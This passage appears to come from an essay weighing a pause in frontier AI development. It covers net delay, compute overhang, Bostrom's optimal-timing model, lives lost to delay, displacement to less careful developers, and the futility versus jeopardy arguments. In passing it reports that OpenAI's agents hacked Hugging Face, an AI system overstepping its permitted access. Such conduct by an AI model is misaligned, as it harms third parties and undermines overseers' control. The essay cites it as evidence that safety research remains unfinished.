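- A small group matches a two-year-old frontier model using fewer than a thousand chips, without copying a larger model's outputs.
- A large secret data centre runs for more than a year before anyone finds it.
- An AI system causes a disaster that kills many people, and a year later no major government has restricted frontier research.

More declarations like the Paris Call would be weak evidence either way, because governments that would never accept a pause can sign them too.

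## What a pause would change if the technology comes anyway

When a temporary pause ends, someone who considers AI inevitable can say that it came anyway. Katja Grace answers that if people mean only that nobody can stop a technology completely, slowing it down a lot would generally be enough. A delay can help even if the technology still arrives, just as a barrier that holds back a flood on Barnett and colleagues' stream for two days gives everyone in the valley time to leave.

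A pause can also change which inventions come first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines that medicine, without superintelligence, is about to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer machine and run about the same risk of dying first as they now run in less than ten. (Five years at today's death rate plus 45 at a tenth of it is equivalent to 9.5 years.)

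A pause that binds only some developers can change who builds the technology first. It can also give everyone else time to prepare. Amodei wants companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Hospitals and power companies, for example, could use an extra year to repair their software before hackers get a more capable model.

### Net delay

Net delay is how much later a technology arrives because of a pause, after any catching up. Suppose a machine is ten years away when a five-year pause begins. If research resumed exactly where it stopped, the machine would arrive in year 15. But chips keep improving during the pause and people keep having ideas, so researchers make up two of the five years afterwards. The machine arrives in year 13, a net delay of three years.

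How much they make up depends on how fast those outside improvements come. Suppose they make research faster by a fraction g each year, whether or not anyone is doing the research. The arrival year T then satisfies

(1 + g)^T − (1 + g)^5 = (1 + g)^10 − 1.

The left-hand side is proportional to the work researchers do between year 5 and year T, and the right-hand side to the work the machine needs.

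| Yearly gain in research speed | Years made up | Net delay | Time from restart to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 6% | 2.0 | 3.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 15% | 3.4 | 1.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.7 years | 5.7 years |

A pause that also slowed progress in chips and outside research would move the result towards the top row. The calculation assumes that researchers lose nothing by stopping. If teams broke up and took two years to re-form, the net delay could be longer than the pause.

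### The dispute over catching up

Bostrom worries about an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause and causes explosive progress when the pause ends. He thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer.

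The last column of the table shows why this concern is reasonable. With a 30% yearly gain, people would see the final ten years' worth of progress in less than six years. But they would also have had five years' warning, and governments could limit how fast companies resumed. The stock of chips might also be small, because companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy them.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a proposal to delay pretraining, the main stage of building a new model, by six weeks while other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers would recover about 94% of the lost time, so dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

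Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study waits like the one Anthropic has promised. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can still use older models that are only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that neither wait would provide the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

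In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) expect more from limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another, and nobody has compared them with a real pause.

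### Does safety research need the newest models?

Carlsmith gives the basic argument for slowing down, which is that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and people fail if they don't have enough of it. He expects AI systems to do much of the work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), but they will need time too.

Some opponents of a pause reply that alignment research would stall without new models to study. They think researchers made little progress when they had only theory to work with, and that a long pause would let plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy. Some also worry that regulation would slow safety research as much as everything else.

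Bostrom also thinks the best time for safety research is once a system capable of AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. If each year of an early pause cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by 5%, and each year of a late pause cut it by 40%, five early years would leave 77% of the original risk, while a single late year would leave 60%.

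In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants a global pause if possible, hopefully for decades. If that fails, he wants careful companies to hold back at the last moment and use their lead to do alignment research with models that are nearly superintelligent. But a company with a two-month lead would gain only two months this way, and it would have to stop just when it was closest to the rewards of superintelligence.

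Lifland doubts that a late pause of a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks that would take many years.

An early pause would still leave researchers plenty to study, because nobody can yet reliably prevent existing models from misbehaving, as OpenAI found when its agents hacked Hugging Face. The claim that research would stall is therefore a weak objection to a six-month pause. It is a much stronger objection to a 20-year one, since researchers might by then have learned most of what they could from today's models.

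### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed argument about how long to wait. He argues that waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. His argument counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view.

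In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If they launch it and survive, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average remaining life when 1,400(1 − x) > 40, or when x is below about 97%. The model leaves out, among other things, the possibility of waiting until the machine is safer, and Bostrom doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable.

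His timing model includes that possibility, with three assumptions:

- Before the launch, everyone has a constant hazard rate of death, m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- After a successful launch, it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400.
- The probability that a launch in year t kills everyone is p₀e^(−rt), so the risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion each year.

A person's expected remaining years of life are then

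E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower. This gives the following waits.

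| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extremely high. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research is fairly slow.

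Bostrom then changes the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, as does valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. Expecting a much better life afterwards favours an earlier launch, and so does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. When he lets the speed of safety research vary, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

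His assumption about deaths makes short delays look too costly. A constant 2.5% a year matches an average of 40 years left to live, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most deaths come later in life. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year. At the 2.5% death rate, people should launch once the risk is about 19%. At 0.75%, they should wait until it is about 6%. With a 10% risk today, Bostrom's figures favour launching at once, while the actual death rate favours waiting four or five years. (The death rate among people now alive would rise a little over that time.)

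Bostrom also leaves out future generations, which could matter far more than anything in the model. In 2003, he calculated that if all possible future people count, a one-percentage-point fall in existential risk could be worth a delay of over ten million years. He also sets aside harder questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. He doesn't think the analysis supports any particular policy by itself.

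Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, object to risking everyone's life for the sake of people who are dying. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, points out that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in such danger. It recommends brain preservation as a better bet. The first point is a good objection to speaking on other people's behalf, but preservation is a poor substitute for a cure, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

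### Three years against two percentage points

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 186 million people, or 2.3% of those now alive, would die during a three-year net delay. If AI would have saved them all, their deaths would result from the delay. If the delay reduced the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 8%, it would save 2% of people on average, or about 164 million, so on these figures it would do slightly more harm than good.

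Small changes to the assumptions would make the delay worthwhile. If AI could prevent only half of those deaths, the loss from the delay would be 1.1%, and the delay would be justified. It would also be justified if it reduced the risk to 7%, or if future generations were given much weight at all. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculate would lead to at most about 21 million deaths, so it would need to reduce the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

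Besides the deaths, a pause would delay other benefits of AI, and Bostrom lists several ways it could backfire. It might cause a recession, or leave people exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects. Strict enforcement might require a powerful system of control that outlasts the emergency. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another when they needed one.

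### The fear that research would never restart

Some people fear the opposite, that a pause would work too well. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on Moore's law and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Only Moore's law would then drive progress. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

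The argument that a restart would be slow is persuasive. Investors who had lost money might well hesitate, and some engineers would have found other jobs. But AI has recovered from funding slumps before, and cheaper computing would make each new attempt easier. If a training run costs $10 billion today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $280 million after ten years and $8 million after 20. A loss of investment could therefore cause a long delay, but keeping AI away forever would probably take a law or a taboo as well.

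In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) sees little risk that people would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time after a pause. She compares the worry to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Bostrom describes how a pause might become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are healthy and comfortable. When they grow old, younger leaders will replace them and have the same reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if one country or an international body controlled the decision.

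### Can a pause be both futile and permanent?

Calling a pause futile means claiming that its net delay would be too short to matter, perhaps less than a year. A pause that stopped AI for good would have an infinite net delay. The same pause can't have both outcomes, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure that a treaty would delay AI by less than a year can be at most 10% sure that it would end AI forever.

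The claims that a pause would be futile and that it would never end may each be true of a different pause. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks is nearly futile, while a treaty that bound every country might last indefinitely. Someone can also think that a single treaty has an even chance of collapsing within months or never ending. That is a coherent reason to oppose the treaty, but not to call it pointless.

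In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described several standard arguments against reform. The futility argument is that a reform won't change anything important. The jeopardy argument is that it will endanger what people have already gained. These two arguments are hard to combine, because a reform that changes nothing important can't endanger much.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which seems to make both of Hirschman's arguments. The two claims are consistent, since a policy can be impossible to get governments to adopt and also harmful if they did. But Amodei's reasons apply to different pauses. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, which could happen if only democracies stopped. He also doesn't want to give up AI's benefits, but people would lose those for long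 only if nearly everyone stopped.

A pause can also be futile in one respect and harmful in another. For example, an American pause might delay the technology by only a few months and let China build it first.

### Displacement to less careful developers

A pause could cause displacement, in which research moves to developers who didn't stop, and the harm comes from who those developers are. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, argues that companies need a lead over their rivals to take expensive precautions. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, their rivals would catch up and companies would take more risks.

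Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 40%, with a 20% risk. The overall risk is 11%. If the careful company pauses for a long time and its chance of being first falls to 20%, the overall risk rises to 17%, even though superintelligence arrives later.

Alexander opposes stopping alone for this reason. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that he ignores a better version, in which a company stops training frontier models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. Suppose the overall risk would fall to 6% if the rival joined. An open-ended pause would then reduce the risk on average only if the rival had at least a 55% chance of joining. If a short trial reduced the careful company's chance of being first only to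 50%, a 23% chance of the rival joining would be enough. Irving admits that a conditional pause may be hard to carry out, because the company's managers would have to interpret ambiguous signs of what rivals were doing.

Countries face the same problem, but a slowdown in the leading country can slow the others too. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. With that advantage, America could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close.

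In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise prefers controlling the speed of research to stopping it, because he thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Export controls on chips help maintain the American advantage. If these controls failed during a slowdown, the United States could lose both its research lead and much of its ability to catch up.
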